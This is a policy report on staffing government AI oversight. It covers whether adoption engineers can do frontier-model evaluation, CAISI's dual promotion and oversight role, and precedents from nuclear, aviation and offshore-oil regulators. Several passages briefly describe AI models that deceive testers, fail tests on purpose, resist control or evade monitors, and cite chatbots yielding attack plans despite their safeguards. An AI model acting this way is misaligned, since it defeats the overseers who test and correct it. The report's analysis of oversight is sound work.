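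Such a fast track would help oversight more if it let fellows change agencies. LawAI had proposed giving them "non-competitive eligibility", a status that former Peace Corps volunteers already receive. People with this status can be hired into permanent federal jobs without competing against the public, but it usually expires one to three years after they finish their programme. It would let a Tech Force engineer move from the Department of Labor to CAISSI. If the law only helped agencies keep their own fellows, more of them would stay in adoption work. Either way, fellows can move to CAISSI only when it has a post to fill, and until then a faster route to permanent jobs would lead mostly to adoption jobs.

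## Can people trained in adoption do catastrophic-risk oversight?

Someone who has built AI tools for a government department could do part of frontier oversight almost immediately, mainly writing the software that runs the tests. But people rarely learn from adoption work how to judge whether the results point to a catastrophic risk, such as a model that could help make a biological weapon or escape human control.

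No study seems to have followed government staff who moved between AI adoption and catastrophic-risk oversight. The evidence on how much skills gained in one job improve performance in another comes from job adverts, research on other occupations and the careers of a few people.

### What each oversight task requires

Building test infrastructure is the oversight task closest to adoption work. AISI's Core Technology team builds Inspect (a free tool for testing AI models), runs tests at scale and hosts models for researchers, according to AISI's *Software Engineer* advert. The job board JobsGlitch lists the duties as adding features to sandboxes (sealed-off computers in which a model can act), making Inspect work with new kinds of model and fixing bugs. Applicants must know Python and write production-quality code. Cybersecurity and cloud computing skills are desirable but not required.

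An i.AI engineer does much the same work as an engineer who tests frontier models, but for different users, and may never have contained a system that could attack its surroundings. A faulty internet connection stops a council's transcription tool from working, whereas an unnoticed connection in a hacking test could let the model attack a real company. A recruit could probably learn the containment rules from colleagues in weeks, and anyone can practise with Inspect before applying.

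Specialist teams need such engineers too. The Effective Altruism jobs board carried an AISI advert for experienced Python engineers to build research infrastructure for its work on chemical and biological risk. AISI's *Research Engineer* advert, for someone to turn research ideas into working tests, also stresses software engineering.

Adoption engineers know how to write prompts, connect models to other software and compare the results. Evaluators use these techniques to draw out a model's full capability, which researchers call elicitation. But an engineer making a tool for benefits staff can stop once it works well enough, while an evaluator whose model fails a task has to ask whether it would have succeeded with a better prompt. *Frontier Lag* (2026) recounts that METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that on some tasks its testing method affected the results much more than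 the model version did.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that treats any single test of this kind as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may later get the model to do. The developer tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests. Adoption staff would seldom have used such a version, because suppliers don't normally sell it. A good exercise for a new evaluator is to take a test that a model has failed and try to get the same model to pass. An engineer who did this for a few months, with someone experienced checking the results, should become useful.

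Judging how dangerous a model is takes longer to learn, though it is easier in cybersecurity than in biology. The Star reported that AISI has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a 32-step attack on a practice corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. An engineer with no security background can see which step a model reached, but needs experience attacking or defending networks to judge whether the practice network is as hard to break into as a real one.

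Some adoption staff, including Tech Force's cybersecurity recruits, have security experience. They may need less AI knowledge than expected. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a research post combining hacking and AI for which deep machine-learning expertise was "welcome but not required". The institute put more weight on adversarial thinking, rigorous experiments and the ability to learn quickly. For work on cyber risk, someone who has defended government networks may therefore be a better recruit than someone who has built chatbots.

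Nobody will run a dangerous biology experiment to check a model's answer. If a model explains how to grow a pathogen but gets one step wrong, an engineer can mark the answer against a list, but only a biologist with years of scientific training can say whether a novice would notice and correct the mistake. According to NIST, even CAISI's own biologists work with outside specialists.

Adoption engineers can still help with uplift studies, which biologists need. These studies compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. An engineer who has run a trial of an office tool knows how to divide people into groups and keep the comparison fair. NIST is consulting on draft guidance for uplift studies, and a newcomer could learn from the draft.

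Adoption specialists are least familiar with assessing whether a model deceives its testers or resists control. Unlike a payroll system, an AI model might behave better because it is being watched, and AISI studies whether models notice tests and change their behaviour. Adoption engineers who have worked with agents know how to read long logs of a model's actions, but few have had to design an experiment to distinguish between rival explanations of a model's behaviour.

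Suppose a model fails a hacking task ten times. It may lack the skill, or it may have recognised the test and failed on purpose. Running the same test another 100 times won't show which, because more failures would fit both explanations. The researcher has to change something that would affect the result under only one of them, perhaps by making the task look like ordinary work. People usually learn to design such tests by doing research with someone experienced, and it probably takes years before they can do it well alone.

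An engineer could contribute sooner to research on control, which AISI's *About* page describes as overseeing AI systems even when they are somewhat misaligned. A monitor that watches an agent and blocks suspicious actions is mostly software, though someone else may have to work out whether a clever model could get past it.

A developer's safety argument is its case that a model is safe enough to release. Reviewing one resembles checking a supplier's claims before a purchase. Internal AI governance staff, who routinely read impact assessments, may be better prepared for this than engineers, but they may not know enough about frontier models to find the weak assumption. If a company argues that its model can't help make a weapon because the model failed the relevant tests, the reviewer needs to know how hard the company tried to get the model to pass them.

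The AI Security Institute doesn't require a research background for every job that involves questions about catastrophic risk. In its advert for a technical programme manager, it wrote that applicants need not be machine learning researchers, but had to understand the work deeply enough to provide "critical challenge". A new reviewer could start with the safety frameworks that developers publish, but would then need to join confidential reviews, because developers keep much of the important evidence private.

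Many adoption engineers have some of the experience needed to investigate incidents, because anyone who runs a live service has had to find out why it broke. They can put together a timeline and trace a fault. But they usually try to restore the service first, and restarting a system can destroy evidence that an investigator needs. When an incident happens at a frontier developer, the company also holds most of the records, and the same prompt may not produce the same behaviour twice. NIST has published key practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI models, and joint exercises with developers would be a sensible way to learn them.

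Enforcing rules is mostly a job for lawyers and investigators, though engineers could supply the technical evidence. Officials have to decide whether a company has broken a rule, hear its reply, choose a penalty and defend the decision if the company appeals. Contract managers have done something similar, but a department that is unhappy with a supplier can switch to another, while a regulator has to prove a breach. Lawyers and investigators from financial or medicines regulators would have more relevant experience. Testers at Britain's AISI and America's CAISI get little practice at enforcement, since AISI has no regulatory powers and developers work with CAISI voluntarily. Staff are more likely to learn it at the EU AI Office, which has a law to enforce.

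### Measuring how close two jobs are

Economists have a way to put a number on how alike two jobs are. Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital?*, treated two occupations as close when their workers perform similar combinations of tasks. Their 2008 draft, *How General is Human Capital?*, explains the method. A German survey asked employees which of 19 tasks they performed at work, such as repairing, teaching or planning. Each occupation then has a profile of 19 numbers, which are the shares of its workers who do each task. The distance between two occupations is:

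Distance = 1 − Σ(qⱼ × rⱼ) / √(Σqⱼ² × Σrⱼ²)

Here qⱼ is the share of workers in one occupation who do task j, rⱼ is the share in the other occupation, and Σ means the sum over all tasks. If each profile is drawn as an arrow, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The arrows' lengths don't affect the distance, which is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when the occupations have no task in common.

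Gathmann and Schönberg combined these distances with the job histories of West German men between 1975 and 2001. Men who changed occupation moved to similar ones much more often than they would have if only the size of each occupation had mattered. As they gained experience, the occupations they moved between also became more similar, especially among graduates.

Wages followed the same pattern. The draft estimates that a graduate who lost a job after ten years would earn 12.3% less in an occupation with similar tasks and 30.1% less in a very different one. In the published article, skill at particular tasks accounts for up to 52% of wage growth. People therefore seem to keep much of what they have learned when they move to an occupation with similar tasks.

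This example applies the formula to three government jobs. The weights are all invented and show how many out of ten people in each job do each task.

| Task | Adoption engineer | Test-infrastructure engineer | Deception researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build software | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Check whether a system works | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Try to make a system fail | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Train and support users | 8 | 3 | 1 |

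Multiplying the adoption engineer's and the test-infrastructure engineer's numbers for each task and adding the products gives 81 + 35 + 3 + 24 = 143. The squares of their numbers add up to 171 and 148, respectively. The square root of 171 × 148 is about 159, and 143 divided by 159 is 0.90, so the distance between the two engineers is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. The same calculation for the adoption engineer and the deception researcher gives 84 divided by 163, or 0.52, and a distance of 0.48.

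In the German data, the average distance between two occupations was 0.24, and the median move by a graduate covered about 0.10. On these weights, moving from adoption to test infrastructure would be an ordinary career step, while moving to deception research would be an unusually long one. The draft assumes that workers carry over less experience the longer the move, so ten years in adoption would count as about nine years in test infrastructure and about five in deception research.

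Five years is surely too many. The formula measures whether people do a task, not how difficult their version of it is, so checking a meeting summary counts the same as checking a recipe for a nerve agent. The answer also depends on how the list divides the work. Replacing the two entries for checking and breaking systems with a single entry for "test AI systems", scored 5 for adoption engineers and 9 for deception researchers, would reduce the distance from 0.48 to 0.36 without any change in the work.

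The German findings are also limited because the data left out women and civil servants and ended long before either of these jobs existed. Wages are a poor measure of performance in government, where pay depends heavily on grade. The finding about experience may still be useful, because it suggests that moving to a very different job is easier early in a career. Most Tech Force engineers are beginners, so they would give up less by retraining than a senior i.AI engineer would.

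### Why a skill may not carry over to an unlike setting

Psychologists use the term "far transfer" for applying what was learned in one setting to a very different one. They have argued for a century about how often it happens. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes a field where some researchers struggle to find any transfer and others see it everywhere.

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed the dispute on studies that compared unlike cases. They set out nine dimensions along which a new situation can differ from the old one. Three concern what a person learned: the type of skill, how performance should change and how much the person has to remember unaided. Six concern the setting: the field of knowledge, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose, the people involved and the form of the task, such as written or spoken.

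These dimensions help explain why a skill may weaken in a different setting. A person first has to notice that the new problem calls for the old skill, and each difference between the settings removes a reminder of it. An engineer who moves from i.AI to AISI's test infrastructure still writes Python in a London office, and the main change is the purpose of the work. An engineer who moves to assessing biological risk also has a new field to learn and new colleagues.

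Barnett and Ceci found substantial evidence of far transfer under some conditions, but they rejected the idea of a single figure for its size and noted that many important conditions remained untested. Those presumably include moving from one kind of government AI work to another. Their framework can show where to expect trouble, but not how much of an engineer's skill will carry over.

### Helping a product succeed or looking for its failures

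Even strong engineers may have the most trouble with the change of purpose. Adoption staff and their suppliers usually want the same thing. If i.AI finds that a transcription model makes too many errors with a Glasgow accent, the supplier has a commercial reason to fix it. Evaluators and developers may have conflicting interests, because a finding that an unreleased model can help someone make a nerve agent could delay a very profitable launch.

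The developer also knows far more about the model than the evaluator does, including what data it was trained on and what the company's own tests found. It can object that the evaluator's test was unrealistic, and it may be right. The evaluator needs enough knowledge to judge whether the objection is sound or merely convenient, and enough confidence to keep asking for evidence the developer has not offered.

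People trained in adoption are used to making a model succeed. This habit helps in elicitation, where the evaluator wants the model's best performance, but it is a handicap in tests of safeguards or honesty, where a good result should make the tester suspicious. An engineer used to adoption might be satisfied after seeing a model refuse 50 dangerous requests, while a good oversight evaluator would keep looking for one it accepts.

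The contrast is easy to exaggerate. Good software testers try to break things, suppliers sometimes hide faults, and frontier developers often cooperate closely with AISI. People can also learn new habits, and their old ones tend to cause the most trouble early on. Still, employers seem to value the right attitude highly. For one post, the Alan Turing Institute put adversarial thinking ahead of deep AI expertise, perhaps because it finds the expertise easier to teach. For the companion post for engineers, it asked for strong engineering judgement instead, so even a team that studies attacks may not need everyone to think like an attacker.

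### What actual cases suggest

One useful case is a test by GAO, the congressional auditor, of whether popular chatbots would help plan terrorist attacks. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid. It randomly assigned each of the four most used platforms as of April 2026 to a scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

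GAO reported on 18 November 2026 that all four platforms produced feasible plans, each in less than 12 hours, even though their safeguards had been triggered. The auditors checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information in the plans was not new, but assembling it without the platforms might have taken weeks or months.

An audit office can therefore find serious weaknesses in frontier developers' products without being an AI laboratory, which counts against the view that only machine learning researchers can do oversight. But the testers may have known more about AI than most auditors do, and they turned to experts to choose the scenarios and judge the plans. They also tested what the public could get from released products. Testing everything an unreleased model can do would have required more elicitation skill and the developer's cooperation.

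Adam Beaumont already knew something about both adoption and oversight when he became AISI's interim director in autumn 2025. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. His official biography, *Interim Director*, credits him with speeding up "responsible AI adoption" across the intelligence community. He had also led an AI research lab and overseen work on AI threats.

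Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, after about a year at AISI, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). AISI thanked him for guiding it through "rapid growth". His time there suggests a senior official with a mixed background can run an oversight body. It is weak evidence about whether a Tech Force engineer could do oversight work, because a director can rely on specialists for technical judgements.

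Nate Burnikell is a better example of someone learning on the job, though he did not come from AI adoption. He had worked on the response to Covid-19, on supply chains and on housing for Ukrainian refugees before he became head of safety at the taskforce that turned into AISI in 2023. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he later led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams. A generalist can evidently learn enough within about three years to manage specialists, though not necessarily enough to do their work.

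Senior people have moved in the other direction too. AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, left to become interim director general for AI in its parent department. Civil Service World reported in August 2026 that he would lead the AI Taskforce, which promotes the use of AI in government. Jade Leung, AISI's former chief technology officer, is now both the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her dual role raises a question about conflicts of interest as well as skills. Leaders probably move more easily than engineers, because in either kind of job they spend much of their time setting priorities and advising ministers.

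There is no clear public example of an engineer moving from i.AI to AISI. i.AI's *About us* page lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the National Health Service and the Ministry of Justice among the places where its former staff now work, but not AISI. Since frontier developers have hired people from i.AI, some of its engineers are probably good enough for technical work at AISI. But those hires may have gone to build products or advise customers, and recruitment pages tend to list famous employers. AISI says its technical staff have experience from leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs, which suggests that it has not relied on government adoption teams.

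These cases show that some people can move from adoption to oversight, but not how often such moves succeed. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many adoption staff applied for oversight jobs, how many were hired and how well they did the work. Neither government appears to publish those figures.

### How far an adoption background goes, task by task

The times below are rough estimates of how long a capable adoption engineer would need before working without close supervision. They are based on the adverts and comparisons above, and nobody has measured them.

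| Task | Useful contribution at the start | Time to work independently |
|---|---|---|
| Building test infrastructure | Most of the work | Weeks |
| Drawing out full capability | Prompts, tools and repeated tests | Months |
| Judging cyber risk | Running tests and reading logs | Months with a security background, otherwise years |
| Judging biological risk | Building tests and helping with uplift studies | Years, including scientific training |
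| Assessing deception and control | Building monitors | Years |
| Reviewing a safety argument | Checking whether the evidence supports particular claims | A year or more |
| Investigating incidents | Reconstructing what happened | Months for the technical part |
| Enforcing rules | Supplying technical evidence | Years, in law or regulation |

An oversight body with vacancies could hire adoption engineers immediately to work on test infrastructure and train some of them in elicitation. If it hired only these engineers, it would run many tests but couldn't interpret the results. A mixed team makes better use of them, because one biologist can design tests and judge answers for several engineers while they maintain the software.

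Most of the training has to happen on the job. AISI gives its staff a stipend and five days a year for learning, enough for a short course but not a scientific education. Pre-release models and developers' private evidence are also hard to get access to outside an oversight body, so an engineer can't learn to use them at the Department of Labor. While CAISI has no vacancies, joint projects may be the best substitute for working there. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports the testing of models that GSA is considering for its USAi platform. GSA staff could learn some of CAISI's methods this way without leaving their adoption jobs.

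## What happens when one body both promotes and oversees AI?

A body that both promotes and oversees AI can learn from each job, but it has a reason to play down faults in the technology it promotes. CAISI, the American centre that tests frontier models, is the best current example. There is no public evidence that it has softened a finding to help a company. Two other problems are better documented: political officials can stop it from publishing, and in 2026 its tests had little influence on the government's biggest decisions about frontier models.

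### CAISSI's two jobs

NIST's March 2026 presentation listed five focus areas for the centre. AI's "diffusion and adoption" came first, and the others were shaping conditions abroad to favour American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of the five is plainly about finding out whether an American model is dangerous, but later slides include the goal of leading evaluations of "frontier U.S. and foreign models" and describe tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. The order of the list may therefore reflect the administration's priorities more than how staff spend their time.

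The centre's projects are better evidence of a mixed remit. It planned round tables with the White House science office on what stops hospitals, banks and schools from using AI, and the results were meant to shape evaluation projects that would "lower barriers". Such an evaluation succeeds if a hospital feels able to buy the product, whereas a test of a model's hacking ability has to find whatever danger is there, even when the result delays a launch.

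### What the agreement with GSA involves

On 18 March 2026 the centre agreed to help GSA, the government's central buyer, evaluate AI for its USAi platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes methods for testing models in officials' real work, guidelines for pre-deployment checks and tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA also lists help with choosing and interpreting benchmarks, hands-on testing and checklists for other agencies. It says the goal is to help agencies "adopt AI faster, more securely, and with greater confidence".

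Suppose an agency wants a model to draft replies to veterans' letters. CAISSI might advise it to collect 200 old letters, write down what a good reply to each must contain, and run every candidate model several times, because the quality of a model's answers can vary between runs. After launch, the agency would repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

Some of this also helps frontier oversight. All evaluators need valid, repeatable tests, and the draft guide in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers both language models and agents. Both a procurement team and someone testing an unreleased model could use it.

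The two roles overlap most in agent security. The centre built a replica of Google's office software, had AI models fill it with thousands of realistic files, and used the replica to study how attackers might hijack an agent working in it. It also built a system that automatically searches for better attacks and measures how much effort it takes to exploit each model. According to NIST's slides, ordinary security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. Both agencies choosing an agent to handle their email and officials assessing a developer's newest model need to know this.

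Agencies could also find failures that nobody thought to test for, which a laboratory can't do. But they would have to record those failures and send them to CAISSI, and neither announcement describes an arrangement for doing so.

Much of the rest is of little use to an overseer because it measures only office work. GSA also needs to test the version that officials will use, with its safeguards on, while tests of dangerous capabilities usually need them off. CAISI and the British institute, AISI, switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparisons in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI also doesn't rely on GSA for early access to models, because it has separate agreements with developers. These give it access before release and waive the terms of service so that staff can try to break the safeguards.

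CAISSI hasn't published how many people work on the GSA agreement. If three of 30 staff worked on it, and a third of what they produced also served frontier testing, oversight would lose the equivalent of two people, a serious loss for a team as small as CAISSI's. But CAISSI may have had the money for some of its staff only because of its adoption remit, since its modernisation loan was partly for adoption.

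### Who decides what CAISSI publishes?

White House influence over the centre began before the autumn of 2026. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it, according to a Reuters summary of a report by The Information. The three senior CAISSI officials whom the White House planned in October to move would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

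On 8 November ABC News carried an Associated Press report based on two anonymous former officials. They said the White House arrangement was informal and that the centre's officials had only recently been asked to report there. The arrangement may be the same as the October plan. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the three have moved.

Earlier still, administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the president's latest executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo relayed in June. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) shows that the Republican senator objected on 30 June. He addressed his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied in Lutnick, which suggests that he thought the White House was in charge of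 the matter. Budd (2026) argued that more research from the centre would help American companies that build models and benchmarks, so promoting the industry can be a reason to publish research as well as to withhold it.

Publication has since partly resumed. On 17 July NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and six days later it released the joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, also Chinese. The item on GLM-5.3 followed, as did the draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) in November. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". But NIST's online list of releases includes no assessment devoted to an American model since the June order.

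Readers can still learn a little about American models from the reports on Chinese ones. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a practice network, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it in 20 on average. These figures suggest that the American models posed the greater hacking danger, but the report uses them to show how far behind Kimi K3 was.

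A wish to promote American AI could explain why the centre publishes mainly on Chinese models, and the administration's AI plan does ask it to evaluate Chinese models, but confidentiality explains the pattern at least as well. Anyone can download an open-weight model and write about it, whereas American developers share unreleased models under agreements that provide for confidential results. The centre's reports on individual models were mostly about Chinese ones before June too, so it is hard to tell how much the order suppressed. However, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published joint tests of American models that had not yet come out, so confidentiality evidently doesn't have to be total.

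The reports on Chinese models also became narrower. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in those models (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack*, 2026). Favouritism towards American companies can't easily explain this, because such findings would have made their Chinese rivals look worse. Khanna (2026) also raised the centre's lack of a permanent leader, and a small body without one may have dropped some of its work.

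ABC News reported that critics of the new reporting line fear officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Others argued that closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

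The argument about prominence is the stronger part of that reply. Closeness adds little to the centre's funding, because Congress sets its appropriation and the administration had already asked for a large increase before it planned to move anyone. Britain's AISI also shows that a testing body can be close to the head of government and still speak publicly. But that closeness helps the public only if the officials who hear an awkward result first can't keep it from everyone else, and after June there is good reason to doubt that this is true of CAISSI.

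The administration has also kept its rules for developers secret. In early August it reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier models but declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group opposed to the administration, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Whether or not that is right, outsiders cannot check what happens if CAISI finds a serious danger without seeing the text.

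### Would a customer look for faults?

A joint mandate can weaken oversight even if everyone involved is honest. A tax agency, for example, might build 40 services on one company's model. If an evaluator then reports that the model's safeguards are easy to break, the agency may have to suspend those services and find another supplier. Its managers will want more tests before anyone acts and a narrower report when someone does, especially if they are judged on fast deployment. When GSA introduced USAi, the head of its procurement arm, Josh Gruenbaum, presented the platform as an answer to the president's call to "accelerate AI adoption in government". The Pentagon's AI strategy goes further and ties future funding mainly to use and effect on the mission.

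Government agencies that use AI want to know about faults that harm them, such as wrong answers and leaked data. They have much less reason to want to know about catastrophic risk, because a model that could help a stranger make a nerve agent may still summarise tax letters perfectly. If someone exposes the danger, the agency loses a good service and gets little in return. A government that buys AI is therefore likely to be a better judge of reliability than of catastrophic risk.

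Supporters of combining the two roles can reply that a large customer gets information, access and bargaining power that a body doing only testing would lack. Its staff also see how systems fail with real users. CAISI has no legal power to make developers answer its questions, but a developer that wants a government contract has a reason to do so.

The 2026 reviews by GAO, the congressional auditor, are a partial test of this. The Army turned down one vendor's price, so buyers have some power. But that power is limited, since the Federal Emergency Management Agency failed to get a product tested after the award and the Air Force had trouble getting information about models. The government seems to get information when it writes the requirement into the contract before signing. A contract could require the developer to give CAISI its tests for dangerous capabilities, but neither announcement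 of the agreement with GSA mentions such a term.

GSA's early AI deals gave the government little leverage over the companies. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1 for a year. An agency that pays a dollar has almost nothing to withhold if it is dissatisfied, and after a year it may depend on the product. The companies presumably hoped for larger contracts later, which gives the government some leverage when it negotiates the next price.

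### The decisions on Mythos and GPT-5.6

The closest thing to a real test of a joint mandate came in 2026, when the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth, formally made the decision on Anthropic's models, which shows that a department that promotes an industry can also act against it.

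But CAISI's evidence seems to have had little to do with the outcome. Transformer reported that the centre apparently tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and that the centre's director at the time, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the model's abilities. The outcome came from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

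This counts against the simplest version of both arguments. The government restricted a major American developer despite its interest in promoting AI, though the administration's hostility to Anthropic may have made that easier. Having the testers and the decision-makers in one department did not ensure that the tests informed the decision. CAISI lacked authority as much as independence, because nobody in government or at the companies was legally required to listen to it.

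Transformer also noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with these models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. Both testers were in departments that also promoted AI, but Britain kept its adoption engineers in i.AI, a unit with its own staff and budget. That separation may have helped AISI concentrate on finding faults. But AISI's much larger staff and budget could alone explain the difference. CAISI may also have found vulnerabilities that the companies did not credit to it.

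### Nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil

Three older American agencies had similar double duties, and each ran into trouble.

A 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible both for encouraging commercial nuclear power and for regulating its safety. In 1961 the commission put its regulators under a separate director. They still fell behind, because their caseload grew about sevenfold between 1965 and 1970 while their staff grew by about half. The division that developed new reactors also controlled the money for safety research, and its director favoured developing a new type of reactor over studying the ones that companies were building. Public hearings in 1972 and 1973 revealed that some of the commission's scientists doubted its emergency cooling rules.

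Congress split the AEC in 1974. Roughly 2,000 people went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and about 7,000 went to the new energy research agency, which also made nuclear weapons. Five years later, a presidential commission investigated the accident at the Three Mile Island power station and found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. Many of its staff had come from the AEC and kept working as they had there. More recently, critics complained for years that a regulator concerned only with safety had little reason to hurry, and in 2024 Congress told the NRC to write into its mission that regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy.

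The comparison with the AEC fits CAISSI's staffing problem better than its powers. The AEC could refuse to license a reactor, but CAISSI can't refuse anything. The government had also invented nuclear technology and still owned many of the laboratories with expertise in it, whereas most of the knowledge about frontier models is in private companies. Separating promotion from oversight would free CAISSI from the duty to promote AI but leave it just as dependent on developers for access.

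Congress applied a much lighter remedy to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Since 1958 the law had required the agency to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing 110 people, and critics accused the FAA of being too lenient with the fast-growing airline. That October Congress replaced "promoting" with "encouraging" in the agency's duties and gave safety a higher priority. The legislators who negotiated the text said they did not intend it to change the agency's organisation or functions, so no staff moved between promotion and safety work.

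Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A House committee later found that the FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own experts in the company's favour. Changing the agency's mandate in 1996 had not made it less dependent on Boeing's knowledge. CAISI depends even more on AI developers' knowledge. But the FAA can ground an aircraft, and it learns from many flights and minor incidents, whereas a catastrophic AI failure may not be preceded by as many warnings.

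The Minerals Management Service, created in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars in royalties and inspected the same companies' rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. The following month the Interior Department ordered the agency to be split up, and it eventually became three bodies, one each for leasing, safety and revenue.

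A review board at the department found that the agency had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or one for every 54, and five inspectors for 23 facilities on the Pacific coast. The Pacific office had the same double mandate but nearly 12 times as many inspectors per facility, so the mandate can't be the only reason inspection in the Gulf was so thin. The industry had grown without a matching increase in inspectors, which must have played a large part, much as it had at the AEC.

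CAISSI earns no royalties when a company sells a model, so it lacks the strongest incentive that the Minerals Management Service had. Instead, agencies pay developers. Offshore inspectors could also shut down unsafe equipment, and they knew where every platform was. But an AI developer may use a powerful model internally for months before anyone in government hears of it.

All three agencies had too few people with enough independent knowledge to check the industry, and separating promotion from oversight did not by itself solve that problem, which is a reason to be cautious about moving CAISI. According to Transformer, legislators have discussed putting it in another part of the Commerce Department or in the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's duty to promote growth may conflict with safety. The Department of War has an "AI-first" strategy, so a move there seems unlikely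 to free CAISI from pressure to promote adoption. The Department of Energy has security expertise, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A separate agency within Commerce would have a clearer purpose, but it would be small and would need its own lawyers, recruiters and computing staff, which NIST can now provide.

Separating the two jobs inside CAISI would cost less. The centre could give frontier testing its own staff and budget, and Congress could require it to publish a summary of each assessment by a fixed date and give a written reason for anything it withheld. The AEC's experience after 1961 suggests that a separate director is not enough if the promoters still control the research money. A publication rule would need an exception for details that help attackers, and officials could apply that exception too broadly. But they would have to put their reasons on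 record, which nobody had to do in June 2026.

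## Will most future hiring go to adoption, and what could change that?

Most new government AI posts will very probably go to adoption, which starts from a far larger base than oversight. Separating CAISSI's two jobs would not change that. But the number of people who oversee frontier developers could still multiply within three years, depending mainly on a few decisions about law and money.

### A forecasting model

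Let A be the number of AI staff working on adoption and O the number working on frontier oversight. Adoption grows at a yearly rate r and oversight at a yearly rate s. After three years:

Adoption staff = A × (1 + r)³

Oversight staff = O × (1 + s)³

Oversight's share of new posts is the increase in oversight posts divided by the combined increase in oversight and adoption posts. The model excludes hiring to replace people who leave. Tech Force engineers serve two-year terms, so replacing them would make adoption's share of job offers higher than its share of new posts.

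For the US civilian government, 30 people is a reasonable starting figure for oversight, near the middle of the range for CAISI. The starting figure of 1,000 for adoption is a guess. Tech Force has about 500 engineers, some of whom do no AI work, and agencies also employ an unknown number of data scientists and AI buyers.

In the first scenario, Congress funds CAISSI generously and its staff doubles every year for three years, from 30 to 240. Adoption staff grows by 40% a year and reaches 2,744. Oversight still accounts for only 210 of the 1,954 new posts, or 11%. The 40% rate is plausible because Tech Force alone could supply nearly all the growth in adoption. If it keeps bringing in 90 people a month for two years each, it will level off at about 2,160 people, which is 1,660 more than it has now.

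In the second scenario, AI tools and tight budgets slow the growth of adoption to 10% a year, while CAISSI gets less money and grows by 50%.

| | Start | Oversight doubles yearly | Adoption slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption staff | 1,000 | 2,744 | 1,331 |
| Oversight staff | 30 | 240 | 101 |
| Oversight's share of all staff | 3% | 8% | 7% |
| Oversight's share of new posts | | 11% | 18% |

The second scenario leaves CAISSI with fewer than half as many people as the first, although it looks better if judged only by the share of new posts.

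Halving one assumption at a time in the first scenario shows how much each of them matters:

| Change to the first scenario | Oversight's share of new posts |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Oversight grows by 50% a year instead of 100% | 4% |
| Adoption grows by 20% a year instead of 40% | 22% |
| Adoption starts with 500 people instead of 1,000 | 19% |
| Oversight starts with 15 people instead of 30 | 6% |

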